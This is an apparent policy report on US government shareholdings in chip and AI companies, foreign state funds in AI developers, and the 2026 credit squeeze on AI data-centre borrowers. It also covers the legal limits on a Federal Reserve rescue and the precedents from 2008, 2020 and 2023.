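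Board papers from the case suggest that Intel had little room to bargain. A Commerce Department lawyer warned Intel's finance chief against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation", according to Primack (2026), in *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder*. The papers also record a warning that rejecting the deal would have consequences. Intel's lawyers dispute that account and say the two sides negotiated a deal that benefited both, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Team's Secret Ultimatum Exposed in Court*. Intel told investors in 2025 that a court or Congress could find the deal unauthorised or void.

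### Forty-one companies

The Cato Institute counts federal stakes in 41 companies during Trump's second term, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. They include producers of steel, minerals, chips and rocket motors. Officials paid for them in very different ways:

| Company | What the government received | What it gave |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | 9.9% of the shares, plus warrants | $8.9 billion it had already promised |
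| MP Materials, a rare-earth producer | Shares and warrants for about 15% | $400 million, a minimum price and orders for magnets |
| U.S. Steel | A *golden share*, which can veto some decisions | Approval of a takeover by Japan's Nippon Steel |
| Lithium Americas | Warrants for 5% | More time to repay a federal loan |
| Trilogy Metals | 10% | $35.6 million |

None of the holdings CBS News describes is in a frontier AI developer. The closest are in two chip manufacturers, Intel and GlobalFoundries. The government agreed to take about 2% of GlobalFoundries.

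The US government doesn't publish a full list of its shareholdings. Roytburg counted about $26.7 billion across 30 deals in July 2026, spread across at least four agencies. Only one, the Development Finance Corporation, has clear legal authority to own shares, and Congress created it to invest in projects abroad. Federal budget rules record share purchases as spending but make little provision for later gains or losses, so no budget document shows the rise in the value of the Intel stake. Congress supervised the 2008 bank rescues much more closely, with a special inspector general and a separate oversight panel.

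Supporters expect the holdings to secure supplies the country would need in a conflict and to give taxpayers some of the profit. CSIS's *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies* describes the holdings as a departure from decades of American policy, which relied on grants, loans and tax breaks. Past results are mixed. The US government made money on warrants from the carmaker Chrysler in 1983 and lost about $10 billion on General Motors shares after the financial crisis.

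### Foreign state funds in the AI laboratories

Foreign governments already own shares in three leading American developers through *sovereign wealth funds*, which are state-owned investment funds. Abu Dhabi set up one called MGX in 2024 to invest in AI. The Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) and two Singaporean state investors, GIC and Temasek, have also taken part in large deals:

| Date | Developer | State investors | Size of the deal | Who received the money |
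|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Anthropic | A company owned by Abu Dhabi's Mubadala fund | About $500 million | The bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX |
| October 2024 | OpenAI | MGX | $6.6 billion | OpenAI |
| September 2025 | Anthropic | GIC, QIA | $13 billion | Anthropic |
| October 2025 | OpenAI | MGX | $6.6 billion | Current and former staff |
| January 2026 | xAI | MGX, QIA | $20 billion | xAI |
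| February 2026 | Anthropic | GIC, MGX, QIA, Temasek | $30 billion | Anthropic |

Apart from the FTX purchase, these amounts are totals for all investors, because the state funds seldom disclose their own contributions. GIC was one of the two lead investors in the February 2026 round, which valued Anthropic at $380 billion. The money raised would pay for about nine months of Anthropic's compute at its third-quarter 2026 rate of spending. State funds therefore helped pay for frontier research, but private investors might have replaced them, since Anthropic had reportedly planned to raise only $10 billion and increased the amount as demand grew.

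These stakes appear to carry few formal powers. The shares that Mubadala's company bought from FTX had no voting rights, and the developers did not mention board seats for state funds when they announced the later rounds. American law gives foreign investors a reason to accept limited powers, because the government committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks scrutinizes a small holding more closely if it comes with a board seat or access to confidential technology.

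Anthropic changed its position on taking money from the Gulf. In 2024 it ruled out Saudi Arabia as a buyer of FTX's shares in the company, citing national security. In July 2025 Wired published a message from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, telling staff that he now wanted to seek investment there. He thought the region could provide $100 billion or more and that Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without that money. He acknowledged that the investment would probably enrich dictators. He still opposed building large training centres in the region because authoritarian governments could gain control of the hardware.

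Amodei worried mainly that investors could gain influence through the prospect of future funding. A developer that hopes a fund will invest again next year may hesitate to offend it now, even if the fund has no votes. His answer was to take only money without conditions that gave the fund influence, and to refuse any later demands. This is harder to do when private investors withdraw.

OpenAI has taken investment from the Gulf and is also building there. MGX was one of the first backers of its Stargate data-centre programme, and in May 2025 OpenAI announced a large data centre in Abu Dhabi. OpenAI presents such projects as a way to keep other countries using American AI. A fund that also helps supply land and power has more influence than its shareholding alone would give it.

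### Proposals for a public share

In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a *Public Wealth Fund*, which would invest in frontier developers and in companies that use AI, and could pass the returns to American households. In June, news outlets reported that the White House was discussing a different arrangement, in which OpenAI would donate shares to the government. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) says that officials had reportedly discussed the idea with Altman for more than a year. Trump confirmed that such ideas existed and said the public could become "a partner with the companies".

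The first figure appeared in press reports in July. According to Mint, Altman had discussed giving the government 5% of OpenAI and had suggested that other leading developers contribute similar stakes to a public fund. By then, Sanders had called for a 50% public stake in companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Trump said that he and Sanders had "certain things that aren't that far apart" on economics.

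At OpenAI's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, 5% of the company is worth $42.6 billion, or about $125 for each American. If the fund holding this stake paid out 4% of its value a year, each person would receive $5. As long as OpenAI makes losses and pays no dividends, the fund would have to sell shares to make these payments. Alaska's oil fund holds more than $100,000 for each Alaskan, and paid each eligible resident $1,000 in 2025. The AI fund would need far larger stakes, or a huge rise in their value, to provide a noticeable income.

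Trump's interest in a government stake in Nvidia became public in November 2026, just after the chip company's board had reinstated its chief executive, Jensen Huang, at Trump's urging. Asked about a stake like the one in Intel, Trump told the New York Post that it was "probably not too late". On 1 December the news site Semafor cited White House officials who said he was serious. He had not raised the idea with Nvidia, and Hindustan Times' *Trump administration eyes Nvidia equity stake amid China chip security concerns* reports that no size, structure or timing had emerged. CBS News reports that Trump had legal concerns, including whether a stake could expose the government to accusations of insider trading.

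The method used for Intel would not work for Nvidia. The Business Times' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake* notes that Nvidia has not received comparable grants that the government could convert. Buying even 1% of the company would cost tens of billions of dollars. Under a January 2026 rule, the government takes part of the proceeds from some of Nvidia's chip sales to China, but this gives it no ownership. Primack argues that Trump has a different kind of leverage over Huang, who owes him his job.

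| Idea | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| 9.9% of Intel | Agreed; Intel has issued the shares, some of them into escrow |
| Public Wealth Fund | Published proposal by OpenAI |
| 5% of OpenAI and other leading developers | Press reports of talks |
| 50% of leading developers | Proposal by Sanders |
| A stake in Nvidia | Public remarks by Trump and reports from unnamed officials |

### New, bought and donated shares

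A public shareholding speeds up research only if it gives the company more to spend or makes its other funding cheaper. Suppose the government wants to own 5% of OpenAI at the $852 billion valuation:

| How the government gets the shares | Cost to taxpayers | New cash for OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| It buys new shares from OpenAI | $44.8 billion | $44.8 billion |
| It buys existing shares from investors or staff | $42.6 billion | None |
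| Shareholders or OpenAI donate the shares | None | None |

New shares cost slightly more because the government's cash increases the company's value. The $44.8 billion would cover almost eleven months of the $50 billion that OpenAI committed to spend on compute in 2026. Spending would increase by less if OpenAI then raised less from private investors, who have so far been willing to provide very large sums.

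Investors who sell existing shares might put the money into another AI company, and employees might stay longer because they can sell some of their shares. Both effects are indirect, and employees made wealthy by a sale may just as easily leave.

Donating shares to the government doesn't change how much cash OpenAI has, but it can affect the terms on which the company raises money later. If investors expected the government to take another 5% without paying, they would offer about 5% less per share. If they expected it to take half, they would offer about half as much, and a company would have to issue twice as many shares to raise the same sum. Sanders's proposal could therefore slow developers that depend on outside investors, unless investors saw it as a one-time event. Google and Meta could instead rely on profits from their other businesses.

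Government ownership could also help a company raise money more cheaply. Investors may assume that Washington will steer contracts to a company it partly owns, or rescue it in a crisis. Intel's shares rose far more than the grants can explain, and SoftBank put $2 billion into the company days after news of the government's interest leaked. A donated 5% stake in OpenAI might have a similar effect, even though the government would provide no cash. Lincicome warns that competitors could pay more to raise money, because investors may consider a company without a state shareholder riskier.

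### What a shareholder can control

A small stake gives the public little control over safety. A 5% owner can vote at shareholder meetings but cannot order a company to delay a model, and may not learn what the model can do before the public does. Taking a stake can even reduce a government's control, as it did in the Intel deal. When the government was giving Intel grants, it could withhold money until the company completed a stage of construction. As a shareholder, it has dropped those milestones and promised to vote with the board. The LPE Project calls this kind of arrangement "ownership without governance".

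A 50% stake would normally bring much more power, but a non-profit foundation appoints OpenAI's directors, and a trust can choose most of Anthropic's board. The government could therefore own half of either company's ordinary shares and still not choose its directors. Any law that created such a stake would also have to change these arrangements to give the government that power.

A golden share, like the one the U.S. government holds in U.S. Steel, could be a more precise method. That share gives the government a veto over listed decisions, such as moving the headquarters abroad or cutting planned investment, and the administration has used it to stop the company from ending production at an old plant in Illinois. A golden share in an AI developer could require government consent before a large training run or a release. To use it well, officials would need access to test results and staff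 who understood them. A president who wanted faster AI development could also use the veto to block a pause, much as the administration used it to protect the Illinois plant, which was politically important.

Public officials have gained influence over AI safety without owning shares. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, it needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to oppose the plan. They secured a commitment that directors would consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits, on safety and security matters. A safety committee kept the power to halt model releases. The attorneys general had this leverage because the law protects charitable assets, so they would not have it over an ordinary company. But it gave them more say over safety than the Commerce Department has as a shareholder in Intel, at no cost to taxpayers.

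### The owner as regulator

Governments decide which chips companies may export, what safety tests they must pass and where they can build data centres. A government that owns shares in one of these companies makes money when it decides in the company's favour. CBS News quotes Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute as saying that "the referee now has a personal stake in the teams".

A small stake adds little to the government's financial incentive to protect AI companies' profits, because the federal government already collects 21% of taxable company profits. A 5% stake entitles it to 5% of what remains, which raises its total claim from 21 cents of each dollar of profit to about 25 cents. A 50% stake would raise it to about 60 cents. If a new safety rule lowered OpenAI's value by 10%, the government would lose $4.3 billion on a 5% stake and $42.6 billion on a 50% stake. The proposal that offers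 the most control over the company therefore also creates the strongest financial reason not to use that control.

The political effects of owning shares could matter more than the effects on the budget. Taxes are spread across the whole economy, while a share price tracks one company and is visible every day. Trump often cites Intel's share price as proof that the deal worked. If millions of households received an annual payment from AI companies, voters might oppose a safety rule that reduced it. They might also demand more care from companies they partly owned, but a payment that rises with profits gives them more reason to oppose the rule than to demand care.

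The record of existing stakes supports the worry about favouritism, although it rarely proves that ownership caused a particular decision. When Apple's chief executive asked for a tariff exemption in August 2025, Trump and Lutnick reportedly pressed him to have Intel make Apple's chips, according to Lincicome. Apple received the exemption, and ten months later Trump announced an agreement between the two companies. The defence company L3Harris won two large missile contracts three months after the Pentagon invested $1 billion in its rocket-motor business. Washington might have wanted more American chips and missiles even if it had owned no shares, but Sandler notes in *State Capitalism in America* that the departments that invested openly promised to use state power to make their investments more valuable.

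Officials' private interests can add to the conflict. CBS News reports that Trump personally holds Nvidia shares worth tens of millions of dollars. The White House replies that outside institutions manage his investments independently.

If every leading developer contributed the same percentage, as Altman suggested, the government would have less reason to favour OpenAI over Anthropic or Google. But it would have a stake in the growth of all of them, and so a reason to resist limits on the whole group. Newcomers would also be at a disadvantage, since the fund would own no shares in them. A fund that held the entire stock market would weaken this bias, because it would also lose money if an AI accident harmed other industries.

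Congress could separate the government's roles as shareholder and regulator by giving the shares to an independent manager who had no contact with regulators and had to publish each vote. It could also require officials to sell the shares by a fixed date. Lincicome wants Congress to order such sales now, and objects to a defence bill that would authorise Pentagon shareholdings with some safeguards. A former defence official, writing in the Financial Times, welcomed the Intel lawsuit because Congress had failed to challenge the administration's reading of the law. Democrats, who won control of Congress in November 2026, have already requested documents on several of the mining stakes. DeHaven expects them to investigate the holdings in 2027.

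## The 2026 credit squeeze and the question of a rescue

President Trump's interest in a stake in Nvidia became public during a credit squeeze. In October 2026 lenders began to demand much higher returns from companies that borrow to build AI data centres, and by 20 November Nvidia's shares had fallen by almost half from their October record. Members of Congress were already arguing over whether the government should rescue AI companies if the market collapsed.

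### How construction came to depend on debt

The largest technology companies paid for their early AI data centres mainly out of profits. The US Federal Reserve (the Fed) found in its Financial Stability Report of 13 November that strong cash flows had kept the companies' borrowing down until 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). Spending then outgrew the cash coming in, and in 2026 the *hyperscalers* (operators of the largest cloud data centres) sold more than $200 billion of bonds in the United States alone, according to Realtid's *ECB varnar för ny kreditrisk*, which summarises the European Central Bank's November review.

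By October companies had borrowed over $680 billion that year for advanced computing, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. This borrowing made up nearly a third of all new investment-grade company debt outside the financial industry, up from less than 6% three years earlier (Schroeder, 2026, *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system*).

Leases and guarantees are larger than the debt. The Fed examined Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle. In mid-2026 they had about $800 billion of debt on their balance sheets, more than $2 trillion of guarantees and contract commitments, and about $1 trillion of leases that had not yet begun. EconoTimes puts the leases slightly above $1 trillion and Mint (2026) slightly below.

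A lease can work much like a loan. If Meta signs a 15-year lease on a data centre that a developer hasn't built yet, the developer can borrow against the promised rent. The debt appears in the developer's accounts, but Meta has to keep paying even if it no longer needs the building.

The Fed's total of more than $3 trillion is a maximum, not a forecast of losses. Much of it is payment for rentals and electricity that the companies expect to use. The total is also not discounted for the delay before payment. At an interest rate of 6%, a trillion dollars of rent paid in equal amounts over 15 years is worth about $650 billion today. The ECB's estimate of off-balance-sheet commitments is higher, at over $4 trillion.

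The ECB also worries that the debt often lasts longer than the chips it pays for. A company that sells a 15-year bond to buy chips with a five-year life has to replace them twice before it repays the bond. Both central banks compare the build-out with the telecoms and internet boom of the late 1990s. The ECB also compares it with the American housing boom of the 2000s, though it does not call AI a bubble. Realtid reports a similar warning from the International Monetary Fund about AI's reliance on borrowed money.

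### Suppliers that finance their customers

In *circular financing*, suppliers invest in, lend to or guarantee their own customers. Fed governor Michael Barr said in a speech on 16 November that hyperscalers and chipmakers had invested over $100 billion in AI developers and cloud start-ups, which spend the money on the investors' own chips and computing time. *Top 10 Risks of the AI Boom to Financial Stability* (Richter, 2026) quotes the speech at length.

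If a chipmaker invests $1 billion in a cloud start-up, and the start-up borrows another $3 billion, the start-up can buy $4 billion of chips from the chipmaker. The chipmaker then records $4 billion of sales after investing $1 billion in cash. Those sales are real, but the start-up can repay its lenders only if other customers eventually rent the chips. Barr also pointed out that the smaller firms will have to replace their suppliers' money with revenue from paying customers.

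Suppliers also give *residual-value guarantees*, which promise lenders that the chips will be worth at least a set amount. For example, a supplier might guarantee $6 billion of resale value on a $10 billion loan. If the borrower defaults and the chips sell for $4 billion, the supplier pays the missing $2 billion. But a crash in chip prices would trigger the guarantees just as the supplier's own sales were falling.

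Broadcom has gone furthest in guaranteeing debt for AI chips. It guaranteed about $30 billion of debt for Anthropic's chips in June 2026, and then a little under three-quarters of a $63 billion successor deal called Project North Star, according to Hindustan Times. The two guarantees total roughly $75 billion.

Nvidia considered a much larger guarantee for OpenAI. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt*, explains that OpenAI has no investment-grade credit rating, so lenders would rely on Nvidia's. The guarantee would have covered the lease and construction debt of a campus in southern Ohio. Separate talks concerned up to $350 billion for chips. Nvidia's shares fell 5% the day after the news, and the company halved its initial commitment. Perera later reported that its offer was capped at $105 billion.

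In August Nvidia announced a plan with six investment firms to raise $500 billion for its customers. None of the firms had to contribute anything, and by late November they had deployed no money. Nvidia had limited its support to 25% of a project's cost, and lenders wanted more. Marc Rowan, the head of the investment firm Apollo, said that without such guarantees "access to capital for a large number of neoclouds is going to disappear". *Neoclouds* are companies whose main business is renting out AI chips.

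### October and November 2026

Investors can insure against a borrower's default with a *credit default swap*. The buyer pays a yearly premium, quoted in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), and the seller covers the loss if the borrower defaults. The premium on Oracle's debt had already risen from under 40 basis points in July 2025 to about 120 in late November, the Bank of England reported that December.

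The sharper rise began with CoreWeave, a large neocloud. On 13 October 2026 the yield on its bonds reached 15%, up from less than 10% when it sold them earlier in the year, according to Protos' *Bond traders predicted CoreWeave crash a month early* (2026). Two days later the premium for insuring its debt for five years passed 1,100 basis points before settling near 1,038. ABC Money's *CoreWeave Credit Default Swaps Hit Record 1,038bp* (2026) reports that the yield on ten-year US government bonds barely moved. Lenders were therefore reacting to AI borrowers rather than to interest rates in general. It also became more expensive to insure the debt of Oracle and SoftBank, the Japanese investor behind much of OpenAI's construction.

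The squeeze soon affected new borrowing. iAfrica's *US Federal Reserve Names AI as Top Financial-Stability Risk* reports that some lenders refused to increase their AI exposure and that companies shelved planned bond sales.

On 11 November Nvidia's board accepted the resignation of its chief executive, Jensen Huang, over a personal scandal that also raised national-security concerns. The board reinstated him eleven days later. On 23 November Nvidia's shares rose 31% to $165.05, which helped end a seven-day fall in the S&P 500 index of large American companies, according to Times Leader's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*.

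Lenders did not share the relief. The German analysis *KI-Schulden* (2026) gives premiums for 25 November. By then, CoreWeave's 2031 bonds had fallen to 74 cents per dollar of face value and yielded 17.9%. The last column below is calculated on the assumption that creditors recover 40% of their money after a default.

| Borrower | Premium in mid-October | Premium on 25 November | Implied chance of default within five years |
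|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | 1,038 | 1,314 | 67% |
| SoftBank | 424 | 501 | 34% |
| Oracle | 288 | 356 | 26% |
| Alphabet | – | 94 (20 November) | 8% |

A company that finances $10 billion of chips over five years pays $2.62 billion a year at 9.75%, the original rate on CoreWeave's 2031 bonds. At 17.9% it pays $3.19 billion a year, or 22% more. That increase is larger than the saving from most of the public loans in earlier sections. However, CoreWeave pays the higher rate only on new borrowing.

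CoreWeave needs to borrow soon. Its interest bill in the third quarter was $846 million, four times its operating income of $207 million. In the first nine months of 2026 it spent $23.6 billion on equipment and buildings, while its operations brought in $5.6 billion. *Die Aktien feiern, der Kreditmarkt warnt* reports that $4.4 billion of debt falls due by the end of 2026 and $6.2 billion in 2027.

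CoreWeave's chief executive, Mike Intrator, says signed orders more than cover the company's debt. Deutsche Bank estimates these orders at over $100 billion, about two-thirds from investment-grade customers, according to UA.News' *CoreWeave CDS spreads exceeded 1,000 bps*. Nvidia has also agreed to buy CoreWeave's unused capacity until April 2032. These are strong reasons to think CoreWeave's chips will stay in use. But the orders are future revenue, not profit, and CoreWeave must first pay for the data centres needed to fulfil them.

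### What 1,314 basis points implies

At this price, insuring $10 million of CoreWeave's debt costs $1.314 million a year. If creditors recover 40 cents in the dollar, the seller of the insurance loses 60 cents. The premium therefore covers the seller's expected losses at this yearly default rate:

0.1314 ÷ 0.60 = 21.9%

Applied continuously for five years, this rate gives

chance of default = 1 − e^(−0.219 × 5) = 67%

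or about two in three. *KI-Schulden* reports a similar figure of 68% from Reuters and the data service ROIC.

The result depends heavily on the assumed recovery rate. If creditors got back only 20%, the same premium would imply a 56% chance of default, because each default would cost the seller more. If they got back 60%, the implied chance would be 81%.

Even with the right recovery rate, the figure is not a forecast, because sellers of the swaps, like private guarantors, charge extra for a risk that tends to hit in a slump. If a third of the premium were payment for bearing that risk, the expected chance of default would be 52%. Few people trade these contracts, so a handful of deals can move the price. Bettors on the prediction market Polymarket put the chance of a CoreWeave bankruptcy by 2029 at 28%, while the swap price implies a 48% chance of default within three years. Some of this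 difference is disagreement, but a company can also default on a bond without going bankrupt.

### What the Federal Reserve may lawfully do

In ordinary times the Fed lends to banks against collateral through its *discount window*, and it does not need the Treasury's permission to do so. A sound bank with losses on AI loans could borrow there as it could after any other loss.

Lending beyond the banks depends on section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act, which Congress added in 1932. At least five Fed governors must normally agree that circumstances are "unusual and exigent", and the Fed must have evidence that borrowers cannot get adequate credit elsewhere. Until 2010 the Fed could use this power to save a single company. Congress then passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which added several limits:

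- A lending programme must be open to a broad group. The Fed's 2015 rule requires at least five eligible borrowers.
- Its purpose must be to provide liquidity to the financial system, not to save a failing financial company.
- The Fed may not lend to insolvent borrowers or design a programme to keep a specific company out of bankruptcy.
- The collateral must be good enough to protect taxpayers from losses.
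- The Treasury secretary must approve the programme in advance.

An emergency loan to OpenAI or CoreWeave alone would therefore be unlawful. The Fed could open a programme for the whole corporate bond market, and an AI company that met the general conditions could use it.

The boundary is less clear for a programme aimed at owners of data centres, for example. Dozens of companies might qualify even if only two or three urgently needed the money. The Fed would have to show that it was trying to restart a market rather than save those few, but few people would have legal standing to challenge the programme. The Treasury secretary, a presidential appointee, could block the programme by withholding approval but could not force the Fed to lend.

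Other routes are also limited. The Treasury controls the Exchange Stabilization Fund, which Congress created to manage the dollar's exchange rate, though officials have also used it in domestic crises. Dodd-Frank provides a special procedure for winding up large financial firms, but an AI developer would go to an ordinary bankruptcy court. Congress could remove any of these obstacles with a new law, as it did for banks in 2008 and airlines in 2020.

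### The rescues of 2008, 2020 and 2023

| Rescue | Public support | Financial result |
|---|---|---|
| The insurer AIG, 2008 | Commitments of up to $182 billion | Gain of about $23 billion |
| Banks, through the Treasury's 2008 programme | $245 billion invested | About $275 billion recovered |
| Carmakers and their finance companies, 2008–2009 | About $80 billion | Loss of about $9 billion |
| Corporate bond facilities, 2020 | Up to $750 billion announced, about $14 billion bought | Small gain |
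| Uninsured deposits at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank, 2023 | All deposits guaranteed | Cost of about $16 billion, charged to other banks |
| Emergency loans to banks, 2023 | $168 billion at the peak | Repaid in full |

AIG is the closest precedent for the guarantees that Nvidia and Broadcom now give. It had sold credit default swaps on mortgage securities, and when the securities fell in price, it owed collateral it did not have. The day after the government let the investment bank Lehman Brothers fail, the Fed lent AIG an initial $85 billion because officials feared that AIG's failure would ruin the banks that relied on those swaps. The 2010 law was partly a reaction to this loan and would now forbid it.

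In March 2020, when the pandemic froze the bond market, the Fed promised to buy company bonds for the first time. It lent to a separate legal entity that bought the bonds, and the Treasury invested $37.5 billion in that entity to absorb any losses. Most of the effect came from the announcement. Investment-grade bonds yielded about 4 percentage points more than government bonds in late March, but only about 2 points more by the end of April, before the Fed had bought any bonds. The facility for buying new bonds directly from companies never made a purchase.

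A company generally qualified only if it had an investment-grade rating just before the crisis. On the same terms, Oracle, rated BBB, would qualify today, but CoreWeave, rated B+, would not. CoreWeave would benefit only if calmer markets made investors willing to lend to weaker companies. Restarting the programme would also be harder than starting it was in 2020, because Congress passed a law in December 2020 barring the Treasury from using its stabilisation fund to back the same facilities again.

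Silicon Valley Bank lost $42 billion of deposits in a single day in March 2023. Regulators protected its depositors, many of them technology start-ups, but not its shareholders or bondholders. The Fed also let other banks borrow against government bonds at face value, even though rising interest rates had reduced the bonds' market value. If a lender to AI companies failed, the state could similarly protect its depositors while its AI borrowers go bankrupt.

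Taxpayers recovered most of their money in these cases, but that would be harder in an AI rescue. In 2020 and 2023, the Fed relied mainly on bonds that were likely to pay in full if held to maturity. Holding AI chips through a crisis does not help in the same way, because they lose value every year.

Congress has also rescued companies on national security grounds. In 2020 it set aside $17 billion for loans to businesses considered critical to national security. The largest loan, $700 million, went to YRC, a trucking company that delivered supplies to military bases. YRC went bankrupt three years later but eventually repaid the Treasury with interest. AI developers that work for the military would qualify much more easily than YRC did.

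### Has a bailout already happened?

Some critics believe that Washington has already begun to rescue the industry indirectly, which Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer call a "covert bailout". A bailout requires a failing firm and government support for it, and none of the recent measures clearly involves both.

Looser bank rules are one candidate. In late 2025 regulators lowered a capital requirement for the largest banks, and two agencies withdrew guidance that had discouraged banks from lending to heavily indebted companies. American Banker's *Fed flags overheated markets as top stability risk* reports a warning that plans to reduce bank capital are reminiscent of earlier credit crises. These changes apply to every industry and have little effect on any one borrower. For example, if a bank could hold $90 million of capital instead of $100 million against a $1 billion loan, and capital cost it 10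 percentage points more than other funding, it would save $1 million a year, or 0.1% of the loan.

Limits on legal liability could be worth more. In 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed shielding AI developers from some lawsuits if they published technical information about their models. Under such a shield, the people harmed would bear the losses instead of the Treasury. It would help prosperous developers as well as struggling ones, and developers wanted protection from lawsuits well before the squeeze.

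The White House's part in Huang's return drew the most attention. Trump told CNBC that "my intervention was very important", and Vice President JD Vance pressed the president's case with Nvidia's directors. IBTimes UK's *Trump Reportedly Joined NVIDIA Board Call* reports that, according to the company, senior officials had given the board input on national security. Mint's *‘Needed for America’s success’* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had wanted new leadership but softened his position the day before the announcement. The one-day rise in Nvidia's roughly 24 billion shares added more than $900 billion to its market value.

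This was extraordinary political support but not a bailout. Nvidia received no public money and was not close to failure, and its sales were still strong. The support could still matter for weaker companies, many of which depend on Nvidia's guarantees. Kathleen Day, who teaches about financial crises at Johns Hopkins University, called the reinstatement a "short-term boost to the stock market".

If lenders had seen the announcement as a promise of rescue, insurance on AI debt should have become cheaper. Two days after the announcement, the premiums for CoreWeave, Oracle and Nvidia were all at record highs, and the rating agency S&P put Nvidia's rating under review that week. This is a rough test because other news also moved these prices, so it cannot rule out a small effect.

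The Intel deal of 2025 comes closer to a bailout because the company needed cash, but the government mostly paid out grants it had already promised. The indirect help is stronger evidence that officials don't want AI companies to weaken than that they have rescued any.

### Contagion and moral hazard

The case for intervention is that an AI collapse could ruin people who never invested in AI. The largest US bank groups have nearly $1 trillion of exposure to technology firms, data-centre developers, private lenders and utilities connected with the build-out. Life insurers, bond funds and private-credit funds hold much of the riskier debt. The rating agency Moody's has warned that weaker borrowers may struggle to refinance loans due between 2027 and 2029.

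The trillion dollars includes loans to companies as strong as Microsoft, so most of it is not at serious risk. In the Fed's 2025 stress test, 22 large banks stayed above their minimum capital after about $550 billion of hypothetical losses. Losses on AI alone would reach that level only if the banks lost over half of their exposure, although other loans would also go bad in the recession that followed. The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026) reports that the ECB also considers euro-area banks well placed to absorb shocks and sees greater weaknesses among investment funds and other non-banks.

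Barr is more worried about forced selling than about direct loan losses. Hedge funds have borrowed heavily to buy shares. If prices fall, their lenders demand cash, the funds sell shares to raise it, and prices fall further. A downgrade of Oracle's debt below investment grade could have a similar effect in the bond market, because some investors are allowed to hold only investment-grade debt and would have to sell. Households might also spend less if their retirement savings shrink.

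Central banks can limit this kind of panic by lending to solvent banks and brokers, so that they do not have to call in loans so quickly. This lending eases a shortage of cash, but it cannot restore the value of a data centre that nobody wants to rent.

Opponents of a rescue worry about moral hazard. If lenders believe there is an even chance that the government would cover their losses, they may charge only half as much extra interest for the risk. A borrower that pays 12%, including six points for risk, would then pay 9%. Its yearly payment on $10 billion of chips would fall by 7%, from $2.77 billion to $2.57 billion, before the government had spent anything. The borrower could then build more, which would make a later collapse more expensive.

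Some objections to a rescue concern who gets the help. *An AI Bailout Will Be a ‘Which Side Are You On’ Moment* (Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis, 2026) argues that President Obama's administration suffered because voters thought it had saved the bankers and abandoned everyone else. *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires* (Sherer) urges policymakers to prepare now to resist bailout requests from large technology companies. Both are political arguments for refusing money to AI companies, and neither is a reason to let depositors or pensioners lose their savings.

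### Why bankruptcy may be enough

A data centre can keep running after its owner goes bankrupt. Under Chapter 11 of the US bankruptcy code, a company continues to operate while a court reorganises its debts. Under Chapter 7, a trustee sells the company's assets to repay creditors. When the telecoms company WorldCom went bankrupt in 2002, its network kept working, and the company emerged from court protection two years later under another name.

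The government can also use bankruptcy as part of a rescue. General Motors entered Chapter 11 on 1 June 2009 and sold its good assets to a new company 39 days later. The Treasury financed the process and received most of the new company, while the old shareholders lost almost everything. This preserved the factories and jobs without rewarding the owners, which weakens the argument that the only alternative to a bailout is chaos.

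AI companies may be harder to reorganise. Chips with a five-year life lose a fifth of it if they sit idle during a year of legal delay. A bankrupt company can also cancel many of its contracts, leaving the other side with a claim that may pay only a few cents on the dollar. If OpenAI cancelled its leases, the cloud companies and builders that had borrowed against them would struggle to repay their loans. Bankruptcy also works best when healthy buyers are available, and an industry-wide collapse could leave few.

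### The House resolution

On 28 October Representatives Greg Casar and Maxine Waters, both Democrats, introduced a resolution against federal rescues of insolvent AI companies. It opposes emergency loans under section 13(3), money from the Exchange Stabilization Fund, share purchases and debt guarantees. It also calls for financial firms that become insolvent through their exposure to AI to go through the existing resolution procedures instead of being rescued. Executives who broke the law would have to give up their gains. The sponsors want direct help for households and better disclosure of AI debt.

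The resolution would not bind anyone even if the House passed it. *Democrats Push to Prevent Taxpayer Bailouts for AI Companies* (Luckey, 2026) explains that it states the opinion of one chamber and does not go to the Senate or the president, so the Fed's and Treasury's powers would not change. Casar wants a vote early in the next Congress, when Democrats will control the House. The current text lapses when that Congress begins on 3 January 2027, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

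The resolution's wording also leaves room for a rescue, because its operative clauses concern insolvent firms, which the Fed is already barred from lending to. A company that cannot refinance a loan during a panic will claim that it is solvent but short of cash, and officials may have only a weekend to decide whether to believe it. The resolution may still influence lenders. If they expect a Democratic House to refuse money for AI companies, they have less reason to count on a rescue that needs a new law.

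### What each outcome would do to model development

If the government does nothing, other companies will probably respond first. The Daily Upside's *Is CoreWeave's Tapestry of Debt Unraveling?* reports that the consultancy Gartner expects more than 80% of neoclouds to stop operating independently. Stronger companies can buy them or take over their leases, and CoreWeave's customers already include Microsoft and Meta. Installed chips would keep training and running models throughout.

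New construction would suffer more. Analysts expect CoreWeave to invest about $50 billion a year from 2027, enough for a little over one gigawatt of data centres at Epoch AI's estimated cost. If CoreWeave could not borrow, it would cancel much of this investment. While chips remain scarce, other buyers would take its share, and total computing power would hardly change. But if many companies could not borrow at once, chipmakers would lose orders and computing power would grow more slowly. Developers might not be affected immediately, because companies such as Anthropic book most of their capacity 12 to 18 months ahead.

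A bankruptcy sale could make existing compute cheaper. If a buyer pays $4 billion for chips that cost $10 billion, it needs only $1.11 billion a year to cover the cost at 12% over five years, instead of $2.77 billion. It could charge much lower rents and still make money, although it would have no reason to lower them while demand was strong. The most likely buyers are the hyperscalers, so AI development would become more concentrated in companies that already have their own models and plenty of cash.

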